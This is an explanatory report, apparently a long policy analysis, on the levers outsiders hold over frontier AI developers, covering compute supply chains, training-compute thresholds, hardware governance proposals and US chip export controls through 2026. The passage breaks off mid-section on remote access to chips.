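# Levers over frontier AI developers: compute controls, law and public legitimacy

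## What gives an outsider power over a frontier AI company?

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. There are only a few, and the best-known American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. (SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, was an independent company called xAI until Elon Musk merged it with his rocket company SpaceX, as NDTV's *Elon Musk Says SpaceX-Anthropic Deal Has An Expiry Date* (2026) reports.) They all need chips, electricity, money, staff, customers and the tolerance of governments, and whoever can withhold one of these has some power over them. A lever is a way for such an outsider to change what a developer does.

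### What a developer makes, and from what

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists data, algorithms and compute as the three technical inputs to an AI model, which skilled people combine. Compute is the processing power that trains and runs models, and it comes from specialised chips in data centres. Engineers measure a training run in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. If 10,000 chips each performed 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second for 100 days without a break, the total would be about 8.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, though real chips fall well short of their full speed.

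Training produces a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone with a copy of the weights and sufficient hardware can run the model without the developer's permission. Some companies publish their weights for anyone to download, and a later order to the developer cannot recover the copies people have already downloaded.

The owner of a chip can restrict access to it because it is a physical object in one place, whereas weights, code and data are easy to copy and so hard to keep from people. Sastry and colleagues add that very few companies can make advanced chips, which is why so much thinking about levers starts with hardware. They also concede that control over large data centres would miss some specialised systems that do impressive and possibly dangerous things with little compute.

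### Who can withhold what

The timings below are rough estimates from contract terms and recent events, and they differ from company to company.

| What the developer needs | Who can withhold it | How soon the loss hurts |
|---|---|---|
| New chips | Chip designers and factories; governments that control trade | Months to years, since installed chips keep running |
| Rented compute | Data-centre landlords | At once if the landlord cuts access; about three months under some notice clauses |
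| Electricity and land | Utilities, equipment makers, local authorities, neighbours | At once for a running site; years for a planned one |
| Legal permission | Legislatures, agencies, courts | Days for a direct order; years for a statute or a lawsuit |
| Capital | Shareholders, lenders, suppliers that also invest | A year or more if the company is rich in cash |
| Skilled staff | Employees, recruits, rival employers | Days for a mass walkout; years for a slow drain |
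| Customers | Businesses, governments, consumers, resellers | Within a billing period if customers pay by use |

Much of the available detail on these dependencies is about Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Before selling shares to the public in November 2026, it had to file a prospectus, Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), with the US securities regulator. A prospectus is useful but slanted evidence. Companies going public routinely list every risk they can think of, as an expert on share offerings pointed out in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, so a risk's inclusion is weak evidence of its size.

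Most of the world's most advanced chips are made in Taiwan, chiefly by one company, TSMC, and Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that new factories elsewhere would not change this soon, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* (2026). If deliveries stopped, existing data centres would keep running, but new ones would lack chips. Changes in access to rented compute take effect faster. When Anthropic secured capacity from SpaceX in May 2026, it doubled the five-hour usage limits on its coding tool for most paying users, an effect that Tom's Guide's *Anthropic just made a staggering $35 billion bet on Claude* (2026) calls immediate. Losing that capacity would presumably bring the old limits back just as fast.

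Electricity and land operate on a longer timescale because the equipment is scarce. Anthropic warned in its filing that transformers, turbines and substations can take years to obtain. Hong (2026), in *Anthropic inks $3.4 billion deal for gas-powered data centers*, reports that the company has committed $3.4 billion to 1.7 gigawatts of its own gas generators, which will arrive only over the next two years.

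Legal permission covers licensing, liability and direct orders. Licensing requires a developer to get official permission before training, releasing or selling a model, much as an airliner needs a certificate before it carries passengers. Liability is the legal duty to pay for harm one has caused. If a model helped a criminal break into a hospital's computers, for example, the hospital might sue the developer for its losses. Claimants are already trying to extend liability further. A coalition of advocacy groups has sued Anthropic and other developers, alleging that they knowingly built models capable of catastrophic harm, according to *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026). Lawsuits take years, but a direct order can take effect within days. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic was ordered to block foreign nationals from its top models. The only way to comply in time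 was to switch the models off for everyone, a software executive recalled in ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (2026).

Investors have less power over Anthropic than its bills suggest, at least for now. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that the company had $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments at the end of June 2026. Hong puts its compute and infrastructure commitments for the year from 30 September at $70.7 billion, so a refusal by investors to put in more would probably have taken over a year to hurt. Anthropic then raised another $81.3 billion from the public, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The new shareholders can't outvote the founders on ordinary matters, because a single special share gives the founders 50.1%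 of those votes. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* quotes Dario Amodei, the chief executive, as saying on the day of the listing that the company would "not bend to either business or political pressure", and reports him saying that the money strengthened its resolve. The cash protects Anthropic less against a regulator or a landlord than against impatient investors, and in the longer run the company still needs either revenue or fresh capital, because its total commitments come to about $900.9 billion, roughly half of it due before 2030.

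Frontier AI companies have few staff relative to their revenue. Anthropic employed about 5,300 people in September 2026, and thezvi estimates its yearly revenue at about $6.6 million per employee. When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, nearly all the employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. The episode shows that staff can quickly change a developer's decision when they act together, but not that they would do so over safety.

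Customers can also leave quickly, since most of Anthropic's revenue depends on how much they use its products, and many of its costs would stay the same if they left. But Anthropic has many customers, and ITPro reports that none brought in more than 10% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, while the five largest together brought in about a quarter. Some customers will also hesitate to leave because they depend on the service. In a poll of 500 American executives by the software company Zapier, 47% said their business would stop functioning properly if its main AI supplier shut off service the next day.

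Everything in the table also depends on two less tangible needs, legitimacy and social licence. Legitimacy is the general belief that a company behaves properly and is entitled to operate. A company has lost legitimacy with a customer who cancels a lawful product because its behaviour disgusts her. The belief varies with the audience. Anthropic clashed with the Pentagon in 2026 over the terms of military use, and conduct that offends a defence ministry may reassure other people. Social licence is the acceptance that a business needs in practice from a community or the public, beyond its legal permits. The Monarch Compute Campus in West Virginia, a vast site that the data-centre company Nscale is developing, has state certification for its private power grid, but its social licence is in doubt. Neighbours complain of flooding and damaged streets, and ITPro's *Reports* (2026) cites a claim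 that 60% of homeowners in nearby areas sold up and moved.

### Owners, renters and landlords

A developer's exposure to several of these levers depends on whether it owns its machines. Infrastructure owners have their own data centres, and sometimes their own power plants or chip designs. Renters get most of their compute from other companies' data centres. The five developers do not all fit clearly into one group or the other.

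Google is the fullest example of an owner. It has its own data centres, designs its own AI chips (called TPUs) and sells the use of both to others. It also rents computing capacity from SpaceX. Kowalski (2026), in *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Compute*, a report from a small outlet that cites SpaceX's regulatory filing, puts the payments at $920 million a month, with a right to leave on 90 days' notice from 2027. Meta is also an owner, though it has bought some capacity from outside clouds since 2025. Both companies have large advertising businesses that could absorb a bad year in AI, and both are seeking new funds for their data centres, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*.

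SpaceXAI, which owns the Colossus data centres in Memphis, Tennessee, rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic, a direct competitor. The rental was partly unplanned. Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, relays a Bloomberg account that the company had run into delays and mismatched chips when it tried to connect Colossus 1 to its other sites.

Anthropic still rents most of its computing power. It owes about $111 billion to Google, at least $110 billion to Amazon, $31 billion to Microsoft, and up to $86 billion to two smaller providers, Nscale and Lambda. It will also pay SpaceXAI up to $120.5 billion over terms that run into 2029, according to the prospectus, as quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). Using so many providers limits the power any one of them has over Anthropic, and so does using several kinds of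 chip. The Decoder's *Anthropic signs multi-gigawatt TPU deal with Google and Broadcom* (2026) reports that Anthropic trains Claude on Amazon's, Google's and Nvidia's chips.

Anthropic is also slowly moving towards owning its computing infrastructure. Under a scheme called Anthropic Direct, it leases chips itself and places them in data centres dedicated to its use. The gas generators are part of the same effort. Anthropic is still only partly independent. When it signed preliminary leases for more than a gigawatt of data centres, it asked Google to back its rent payments, according to The Star's *Anthropic pursues data center leases, seeks financial backing from Google* (2026).

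OpenAI at first rented its computing power from Microsoft, and by the end of 2025 it had added large contracts with Oracle, CoreWeave and Amazon. It is also investing in new sites through Stargate, a data-centre programme whose partners include Oracle and SoftBank. Its dependence on other companies for computing power is closer to Anthropic's than to Google's.

Amazon, Microsoft and Google therefore rent computing capacity to companies whose models compete with their own. Microsoft also rents capacity itself, and was the first customer to sign up at the Monarch campus. SpaceX's contract with Anthropic shows that a supplier could in principle take its machines back. In a May 2026 post quoted in The Telegraph India's *Elon Musk says SpaceX signed six-month Colossus AI lease agreement with Anthropic*, Musk described the contract as a 180-day lease that either side could then end with 90 days'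 notice, and said of the machines that "we might need it back at some point". The parties have since amended the terms. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares the two companies' filings and finds that notice on the two current agreements can be given no earlier than January and March 2027, so the agreements can end no earlier than April and May.

A compute supplier that can cut off an AI developer may have financial reasons not to. SpaceX would give up about $3.1 billion a month. Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) reports that 47% of Anthropic's 2025 sales went through Amazon and Google, which own shares in the company and resell its models. Anthropic warned investors that such ties could create conflicts of interest and reduce its access to compute, but it was referring to commercial conflicts. Nothing in these contracts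 suggests that a supplier would cut off a developer for being careless with a dangerous model.

### Three purposes

People may use a lever for three different purposes. The first is to keep a capability from certain users, such as a foreign army or a criminal group. The second is to slow or stop development, whoever is doing it. The third is to make a developer more careful, so that it tests longer, guards its weights better, or holds back a model it cannot yet control.

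A lever that serves one purpose may be useless for another, so two levers can't be compared for effectiveness without specifying the purpose. If a government bans the sale of advanced chips to a rival country and smugglers don't get around the ban, the rival has less compute, as intended. But the ban puts no pressure on a domestic developer to test its models more thoroughly, and may even make chips easier for it to buy. If a court makes that developer pay heavily for a harmful release, the company has a reason to take more care next time, but the rival country's army is unaffected.

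Each goal also needs different evidence of success. If the goal is to keep a capability from certain users, one would measure how many chips or how much model access still reached them. If it is to slow development, one would have to estimate when a given capability would have arrived otherwise, which is much harder. If it is to make a company more careful, one would look for precautions that the company would not have taken anyway, but the company has a strong incentive to claim that it was already going to take them.

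The purposes can support each other, since slowing developers can give them time to be more careful. In a September 2026 essay, quoted by Moran, Amodei argued that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, provided that developers spent the time on safety work. A delay that developers spend building bigger data centres postpones the risk without reducing it. A lever that slows only one company may also just give the lead to a less careful competitor. Anthropic acknowledged in its prospectus that its own safety measures could slow its progress relative to rivals without similar constraints.

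Sastry and colleagues instead divide the field by what a regulator gains from control over compute: visibility into who is building what, influence over how compute is allocated, and the ability to enforce rules. These capacities can serve any of the three purposes. For example, a duty to report large training runs would help an agency that wants to stop the runs as much as one that wants to inspect safety tests.

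### Yardsticks for comparing levers

Once the purpose is fixed, six questions allow a fair comparison.

Levers differ in who can use them. Only a handful of governments can cut off advanced chips, while any customer can cancel a subscription. A lever that many people can use is harder to block, but those people are also harder to coordinate.

A lever's speed depends on both how long it takes to put in place and how long it then takes to affect the developer. A statute may take years to pass and then apply immediately, while a ban on new chips can take effect overnight but not hinder the company for a year.

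Precision is how much of the effect falls on the intended target. The summer 2026 order targeted foreign nationals but caused every customer to lose access to the models.

A lever's reach is the range of developers and activities it can affect. Companies that rent out computing power can put pressure on developers who rent from them much more easily than on developers who own their hardware. Pressure on any developer does not affect model weights that other people have already downloaded.

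How long a lever lasts depends on how well the developer can adapt. A company that buys its own generators has less to fear from a utility. Better algorithms and chips let developers do more with less hardware, which Sastry and colleagues count among the weaknesses of compute controls. Developers can also put pressure on whoever holds the lever. *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox* (Singh and Reuel, 2025) describes how states and AI companies can constrain each other, and lists lobbying, the threat of relocation and the economic dependence of whole countries as the companies' means. The paper relies on case studies rather than measurements, so it shows what companies can do but not how often they succeed.

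Side effects are the harms a lever causes to everyone else. Monitoring data centres can expose private or commercially sensitive information, and an authority that decides who gets compute gains a great deal of power. Side effects can also be mundane, as when Anthropic's models became unavailable in the summer and businesses that had built their work around them had to find a replacement quickly.

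## How does control over computing hardware work, and what can it reach?

A government that controls the supply of chips can keep them from certain countries, or let a company have them only if the company reports its training runs, tests its models or accepts inspections. Sastry and colleagues argue that four properties make compute better suited to this kind of control than data, algorithms or skilled people.

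Compute is detectable, since a large training run needs thousands of chips working together in a building that uses a lot of electricity. It is also excludable, meaning that people can be denied access to it, because chips are physical objects. Algorithms mostly are not excludable. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption method. Compute is quantifiable because an inspector can count chips and look up their speed, while nobody has a good unit for the talent of a research team. Its supply is also concentrated in a few companies. Sastry and colleagues rate compute "high" on all four properties and the other three inputs "high" on none, though these ratings are judgements rather than measurements.

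Detection can still fail. Someone could hide a data centre underground or inside another industrial site, though this would cost more. Even when a data centre is visible, a satellite photograph doesn't show whether its computers are training an AI model or simulating the climate.

A government could use these properties in three ways. It could keep a register of advanced chips to see who is building what. It could enforce a ban on dangerous training runs by requiring chips that start a large run only after several parties have approved it cryptographically, which Sastry and colleagues compare to the locks on nuclear weapons. It could also influence how much compute developers get by setting up a compute reserve. Governments would buy most of the leading chips at market price and release them at a rate they considered safe. If officials decided at a six-monthly review that progress was too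 fast, they might fill half of each company's order and hold the rest. A reserve would be expensive because chips lose value in storage.

### From the lithography machine to the data centre

Chipmaking depends on lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns on silicon. The most advanced chips need machines that use extreme ultraviolet light, and according to Sastry and colleagues, the Dutch company ASML was the only company making these machines in 2024. They took decades and billions of dollars to develop, so a competitor is unlikely to appear quickly.

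Factories then use the machines to make chips that other companies have designed. Counterpoint Research's *Global Semiconductor Foundry Market Share* puts TSMC's share of this contract manufacturing at 73% in the first quarter of 2026, up from 69% at the end of 2024. These figures cover chips of every kind. TSMC had about 90% of the contract market for advanced chips in 2020.

TSMC has competitors in making the most advanced chips. TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) reports that Intel and Samsung released chips made with the newest "2-nanometre" processes in early 2026, while TSMC's first was not due until the third quarter. But those were processors for laptops and phones, so they don't show that an AI developer could easily take its orders elsewhere. TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) also describes continuing shortages of capacity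 in the advanced processes that AI chips need.

AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which sits in the same package as the processor and feeds it data quickly. According to Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share*, SK Hynix had 50% of this market in the second quarter of 2026, down from 64% a year earlier, while Samsung had 33% and Micron 18%. The market now depends less on one company, but the same three still supply practically all of it.

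Nvidia leads in chip design. Sastry and colleagues put its share of data-centre GPUs, the processors that most AI developers use, at over 90%. That estimate uses figures from 2021 to 2023 and excludes custom chips such as Google's TPUs. No single company dominates the data centres that house the finished chips. In 2024 Amazon, Microsoft and Google had most of the sites outside China that could train large models, and SpaceXAI has since started renting out computing capacity too.

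The chip supply chain is narrow even compared with that of nuclear technology. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, counts one to three companies at many of its steps, while each of the goods that nuclear exporters jointly control has 6 to 59 manufacturers. But the chokepoints are in several countries, so the United States can't use ASML, TSMC or SK Hynix as a lever without some cooperation from the Netherlands, Taiwan or South Korea, or some way to pressure them. Controls can be limited to data-centre AI chips, which Sastry and colleagues estimate made up less than 1% of the high-end chips produced in 2022, so the rules need not affect phones or laptops.

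### A training run in numbers

Suppose a developer wants to train a model using 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, on chips that each deliver 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second. That is about 40% of the top speed of an Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022. The run would take 1.25 × 10<sup>12</sup> chip-seconds, or about 14.5 million chip-days. The developer would need roughly 145,000 chips for 100 days, or half as many for 200.

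A server with eight H100s draws 10.2 kilowatts, so 145,000 chips would draw about 185 megawatts, not counting cooling and networking. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 140 data centres above 100 megawatts existed in 2023, so an agency looking for this run would have had a short list of places to check. Renting the chips would cost $1.9 billion at the price of about $5.60 per chip-hour that Sastry and colleagues use.

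The effect of a tenfold gain in efficiency would depend on whether the algorithms improve, so that training the same model takes fewer operations, or the chips do, so that each one performs more operations a second.

| | Original run | Algorithms ten times better | Chips ten times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total operations | 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> |
| Chip-days | 14.5 million | 1.45 million | 1.45 million |
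| Chips needed for 100 days | 145,000 | 14,500 | 14,500 |
| Power for the servers | 185 MW | 18 MW | 18 MW, if each chip draws the same power |
| Above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Either way, the run becomes much harder to find. An 18-megawatt cluster could share a building with ordinary business computing, and a developer could divide it among several landlords. Better algorithms would also bring the run below a legal threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP without making the model less capable. Faster chips would not, because the law counts operations, and faster chips don't reduce their number. With better algorithms, the run would still cost about $190 million at the same rental price, which is beyond a hobbyist or a university department.

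### The instruments and how ready they are

Many proposals for controlling compute depend on hardware that nobody has built. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) sorts 20 mechanisms into four tiers: currently deployable, near-term, in need of research and development, and speculative. The ratings are based on published literature, not new tests. "Currently deployable" means that a working prototype or product exists, even if no regulator uses it.

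| Instrument | State of development | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Training-compute thresholds with reporting by developers | In use in law | Currently deployable |
| Cloud billing records and suspension of accounts | In commercial use | Currently deployable |
| Identity checks on large cloud customers | Part of a US order of 2023, since revoked | Near-term |
| Location checks that time a chip's replies | Prototype stage | Near-term in software; stronger hardware versions need research |
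| Time-limited licences enforced by the chip | Proposal that builds on existing security features | Needs research and development |
| Approval of each large run by several parties | Proposal | Speculative |

Training-compute thresholds are the simplest of these. Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, and its developer then has extra duties. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in 2027, set the threshold at 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. Using the chips in the example, a developer would reach the European threshold in 100 days with about 2,900 chips and the American one with about 29,000. In 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 also required developers to report to the federal government above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, but President Trump revoked the order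 in January 2025.

These thresholds rely on developers to report their compute honestly. Ansari finds that neither the EU nor the United States has an independent technical means of checking the reported figures. Developers can also avoid a threshold lawfully. A developer can train a large "teacher" model, keep it private, and use its answers to train a smaller one for sale, which is called distillation. It can also fine-tune an existing model, meaning train it further for a particular purpose, which typically takes less than 1% of the original compute.

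Cloud providers could check some of these figures. Their billing records show the number and type of chips a customer uses, how long the customer uses them and how the chips are connected. Software can often recognise AI training from signs such as power use and network traffic. In one set of tests that Ansari cites, it was 95% accurate across ten kinds of model. However, nobody has systematically tested it against customers who disguise their work.

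Identity checks would add the customer's name, owners and stated purpose, much as banks must identify their account holders. Providers could also track each customer's total chip-hours and raise an alert as the total approached a legal threshold, without looking at the customer's code or data. A customer could still avoid an alert by splitting the work across providers. Training BLOOM, an openly available language model, took 5.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, and an analysis by the research institute RAND found that the training could in theory have passed as 58 separate runs of 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP. Providers would have to share customer information with each other or with a regulator to detect this.

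Location checks rely on the speed of light. A server in a known place sends the chip a coded challenge, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key. Light travels 3,000 kilometres in 10 milliseconds, so if the reply arrives within that time, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. The owner can delay the reply but can't speed it up. Ansari cites an estimate by Brass and Aarne that several dozen such servers would be enough and would cost less than $1 million over several years. Existing H100s have security hardware that could support the scheme, which would help catch exported chips that were later moved to a forbidden country.

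A time-limited licence would give a government more control. The chip would check for a signed digital permit and slow down or stop once the permit expired. In one RAND design, expiry would cut performance to 1% of normal. Petrie, another researcher whose work Ansari reviews, proposes scattering thousands of small locks across each chip, so that disabling one would leave the rest working. Ten thousand of them would take up less than 1% of an H100.

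The main obstacle is time. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need between 18 months and four years to develop such features, and that it would take another four years for enough chips to have them. If work had begun in April 2026, when Ansari's paper appeared, the features would have become widespread between late 2031 and spring 2034. Security is also difficult because the owner physically holds the chip and can attack it with laboratory equipment. Ansari argues that the protections need not be perfect, as long as breaking them costs a company more than obeying the rule and an attack by a state at least leaves traces that an inspector can find.

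*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" that combines licences, a worldwide chip register and chips that halt after a set number of operations. One author belongs to PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to frontier development, but the paper concedes that some of the hardware is not ready to deploy.

### Do the controls wear out?

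The most common objection is that efficiency gains make compute controls weaker every year. Sastry and colleagues accept this for any fixed level of capability. After two tenfold gains in algorithmic efficiency, the example run would need only 1,450 chips for 100 days, and a government could hardly keep that many from everyone it distrusted. They reply that the leading developers benefit from the same gains and still buy more chips, because more compute continues to produce better models. The most capable models at any time would still come from a few companies with huge data centres. Belfield, drawing on a 2024 forecast, thought a run of 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP possible by 2030, 400 times the size of the example run.

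If that reply is right, compute controls can continue to constrain the frontier companies even after they stop limiting access to older capabilities. This matters less to someone who wants OpenAI or Google to be more careful than to someone who wants to keep a particular dangerous capability out of circulation permanently, because chip controls can only delay its spread.

The reply also assumes that frontier training will stay in large, identifiable data centres. Startups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) on machines on different continents, connected by the ordinary internet. One project, INTELLECT-1, exchanged updates only once every 38 minutes, so its network traffic would have been hard to recognise. Researchers don't know whether these methods can keep up as frontier models grow. Even if they can, developers would still need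 to get chips, so distributed training would weaken export bans and purchase records less than it would weaken satellite surveillance.

Another objection is that a developer can make a model more capable during inference, when the trained model is run, by letting it reason for longer or by generating many answers and choosing the best. This computation does not count towards a training threshold, so two models on the same side of the threshold may differ greatly in what they can do. This seems a serious weakness in the thresholds but a smaller one in control over chips, because inference also needs hardware. Sastry and colleagues point out that a popular service needs thousands of chips, and that inference already accounted for about 60% of the energy Google used for machine learning in 2019–2021. But a single copy of a model may need only a few dozen chips, so a criminal group with stolen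 weights could run one without attracting attention, and controls on large data centres would do little to prevent this.

Gupta and Reddie (2026), in *The LLM Mirage*, make the more basic criticism that compute is a poor measure of danger. Ukraine's armed forces use models about a thousand times smaller than the smallest large language models, on hardware with about a fourteenth of the power of a leading Nvidia chip. Zhousidun, a Chinese-made dataset, is meant for training a small system to find the radar and missile components on American and allied destroyers. No training threshold in force would catch either kind of model. Gupta and Reddie add that US officials never defined the weapons use they wanted to prevent, which let them easily renegotiate chip limits as an industrial matter when their priorities changed.

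Civilian examples also show how much can be done with little compute. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the structure of proteins better than people can, took less than 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP to train. Researchers removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat with one GPU and $200. *Why Context, Not Compute, is the Key to AI Governance* (Frazier and Reddie, 2025) makes an analogy to cars, in which a small Fiat driven at 90 miles an hour by an inexperienced teenager is more dangerous than a big pickup truck going 10. Frazier and Reddie want regulators to look at a model's training data and intended use.

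Belfield gives the best reply to this. Regulating capabilities would be more direct, but people often learn what a model can do only after it has been trained or even released, and by then someone may have stolen it. A developer can estimate a run's compute before it starts, so a regulator can use a compute threshold to identify in advance which runs to examine. A threshold also spares small companies the expense of compliance. Frazier and Reddie themselves accept that compute could trigger closer scrutiny, so they disagree with Belfield less than their title suggests.

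A regulator can also adjust the compute threshold. Executive Order 14110 set a threshold of 10<sup>23</sup> operations, a thousandth of its general one, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest lowering the general threshold whenever a new model matches an older one's test results with less compute. That would account for more efficient training, but it would not catch the small military systems that Gupta and Reddie describe. A threshold low enough to catch those would also cover a great deal of harmless research. Their examples are strong evidence against relying on compute to keep AI weapons from a foreign army, but much weaker evidence against using it to decide which few companies must test their largest models.

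### Can a government cut off a developer at home?

Technical control over chips does not by itself give a government legal power over a domestic company. In the United States, however, the Defense Production Act allows the Department of Defense to order standard products and require suppliers to serve it ahead of other customers, as Sastry and colleagues explain. With enough money, the government could use this power to buy chips that a developer was waiting for. This would slow the developer indirectly, but the chips already in its data centres would keep running.

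Belfield proposes more direct regulation, under which companies could accumulate large numbers of advanced chips only if they submitted to oversight. At first, they would have to notify the government before a frontier training run. Later, they would also have to submit a risk assessment, and eventually obtain approval. This too would mainly affect a developer's next data centre.

The quickest way to control a developer's use of machines already in operation is through the cloud company that rents them out. Cloud companies routinely suspend customers who break their terms, and a regulator could require them to suspend a developer that had failed a safety audit. Sastry and colleagues would not leave that decision to the cloud companies, which lose revenue whenever they refuse a customer. Suspension would affect developers that rent their computing hardware, such as Anthropic, far more than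 those that own it, such as Google. Hardware licences would remove that difference because they work on any chip that has them, whoever owns it, but a government could not add the full locks to chips already installed.

A government that tried to require such features would probably face a legal fight. Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio (2024), in *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance*, expect objections over privacy and trade secrets even to chips that only report how a company is using them. They cite the FBI's 2016 demand that Apple help it get into a suspected terrorist's iPhone. Apple challenged the FBI's right to demand this, but the FBI found another way into the phone before the court heard the dispute, so the case never settled how far the government can compel a technology company to open up its devices. Bernabei and colleagues were somewhat encouraged that several AI companies had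 promised to share safety information with the government. But those promises were voluntary, and a company willing to share test results may still sue to stop officials from switching off its chips.

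## What have export controls on chips achieved?

Export controls are the best-tested form of compute control. They require government permission before a product or technology goes to a foreign country or person. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, issues the licences for AI chips. Its rules also cover advanced chips that foreign factories make with American technology, so a chip shipped from Taiwan to Malaysia can need an American licence.

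### Chips designed to fit the limits

In October 2022, BIS began to require licences to export advanced AI chips, and the equipment for making them, to China, citing China's military modernisation. BIS's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* gave the same reason when BIS tightened the rules a year later.

The 2022 rule covered chips that exceeded both of two limits, one on processing power and one on how fast they exchanged data with other chips. Nvidia's A100 exceeded both. Within weeks Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which was legal to sell because it calculated just as fast but exchanged data more slowly. Nvidia later added the H800, a similar variant of the H100 that was also legal to sell.

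In October 2023, BIS replaced its test of link speed with one of performance density, a chip's processing power divided by its area. According to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023), BIS also asked for advance notice of sales of some chips in a "gray zone" below the limits, and extended licensing requirements to 43 countries to stop buyers from getting around the rules through third parties.

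The agency's measure of processing power, in BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), is total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second) × (length of the numbers in bits)

The formula includes a 2 because engineers count each multiply-and-add step as two operations. An H100 can perform at most 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, or 494.5 trillion steps, so its TPP is 2 × 494.5 × 16 = 15,824. On 8-bit numbers it performs twice as many operations, but each number is half as long, so the result is the same. Nvidia also advertises speeds twice as high, which the chip reaches by skipping some of the zeros in its calculations, but BIS counts only the speed without this shortcut.

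Nvidia responded to the 2023 rule with the H20, which has a TPP of 2,368, just under the limit of 2,400 for a chip of its density. The H20 was slow at calculation but had faster memory than the H100, which made it better at running models than one would expect from its TPP. Chip designers can aim just below a published limit, and no single number measures everything that makes a chip useful.

### A worldwide rule, then sales to China

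In December 2024, BIS added controls on the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, as part of a package of rules meant to make it harder for China to produce its own advanced chips. A month later, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS issued the AI diffusion rule, which required a licence to export advanced chips anywhere in the world.

The diffusion rule put countries into three groups, according to Mondaq's *US Department Of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025). Eighteen allies could buy chips without limit. China and other countries under American arms embargoes could expect a refusal. Every other country had a default allowance of 790 million TPP, or about 50,000 H100s. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) puts the exemption for small orders at up to 26.9 million TPP a year for each recipient, which is about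 1,700 H100s.

The rule also covered model weights. A developer that had trained an unpublished model with 10<sup>26</sup> or more operations would have needed a licence to send the weights abroad. Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025) reports that BIS planned to refuse these licences by default for destinations outside the allied group.

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the diffusion rule. That month the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, amid protests from industry and allied governments (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). BIS formally rescinded it only in November 2026. The rule therefore provides no evidence on whether worldwide licensing works, though it shows that suppliers and allies can help stop a rule before it takes effect.

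Nvidia was also pressing for sales to China. In April 2025 the US government had stopped its H20 chip sales there with an is-informed letter, a notice to a single company that it now needs a licence for a named item. In May Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, called the export controls a failure and said they had helped Chinese competitors. Nvidia stood to gain from looser controls, but his argument has some force, since a Chinese company that can't buy from Nvidia becomes a customer for a Chinese chipmaker. Huang met Trump in July, and within days Nvidia announced that the government would allow H20 sales to China. In August the company agreed to give the government 15% of the revenue from those sales.

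In December, Trump said that Nvidia could also sell China the H200, in return for 25% of the revenue. The H200 has the same total processing performance (TPP) as the H100, nearly seven times that of the H20. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the change into law in January by moving certain chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Its conditions cap shipments of a product to China and Macau at half of what American customers receive. They also require the buyer to screen its own users, so that prohibited parties can't use the chips remotely.

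The January policy was therefore much weaker than the 2023 policy. The United States still withheld Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, but it was willing to sell chips to China that it had spent two years trying to keep out of the country.

### Renting what they could not buy

Chinese companies could also rent computing power through remote access, which means using chips or models over a network without possessing them. As the United States tightened its controls, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips, and National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) attributes much of this to data centres that served Chinese customers. Renting appeared to be legal. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had advised that its regulations did not cover providing computing capacity,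 because the provider sends no goods, software or technology to the user.

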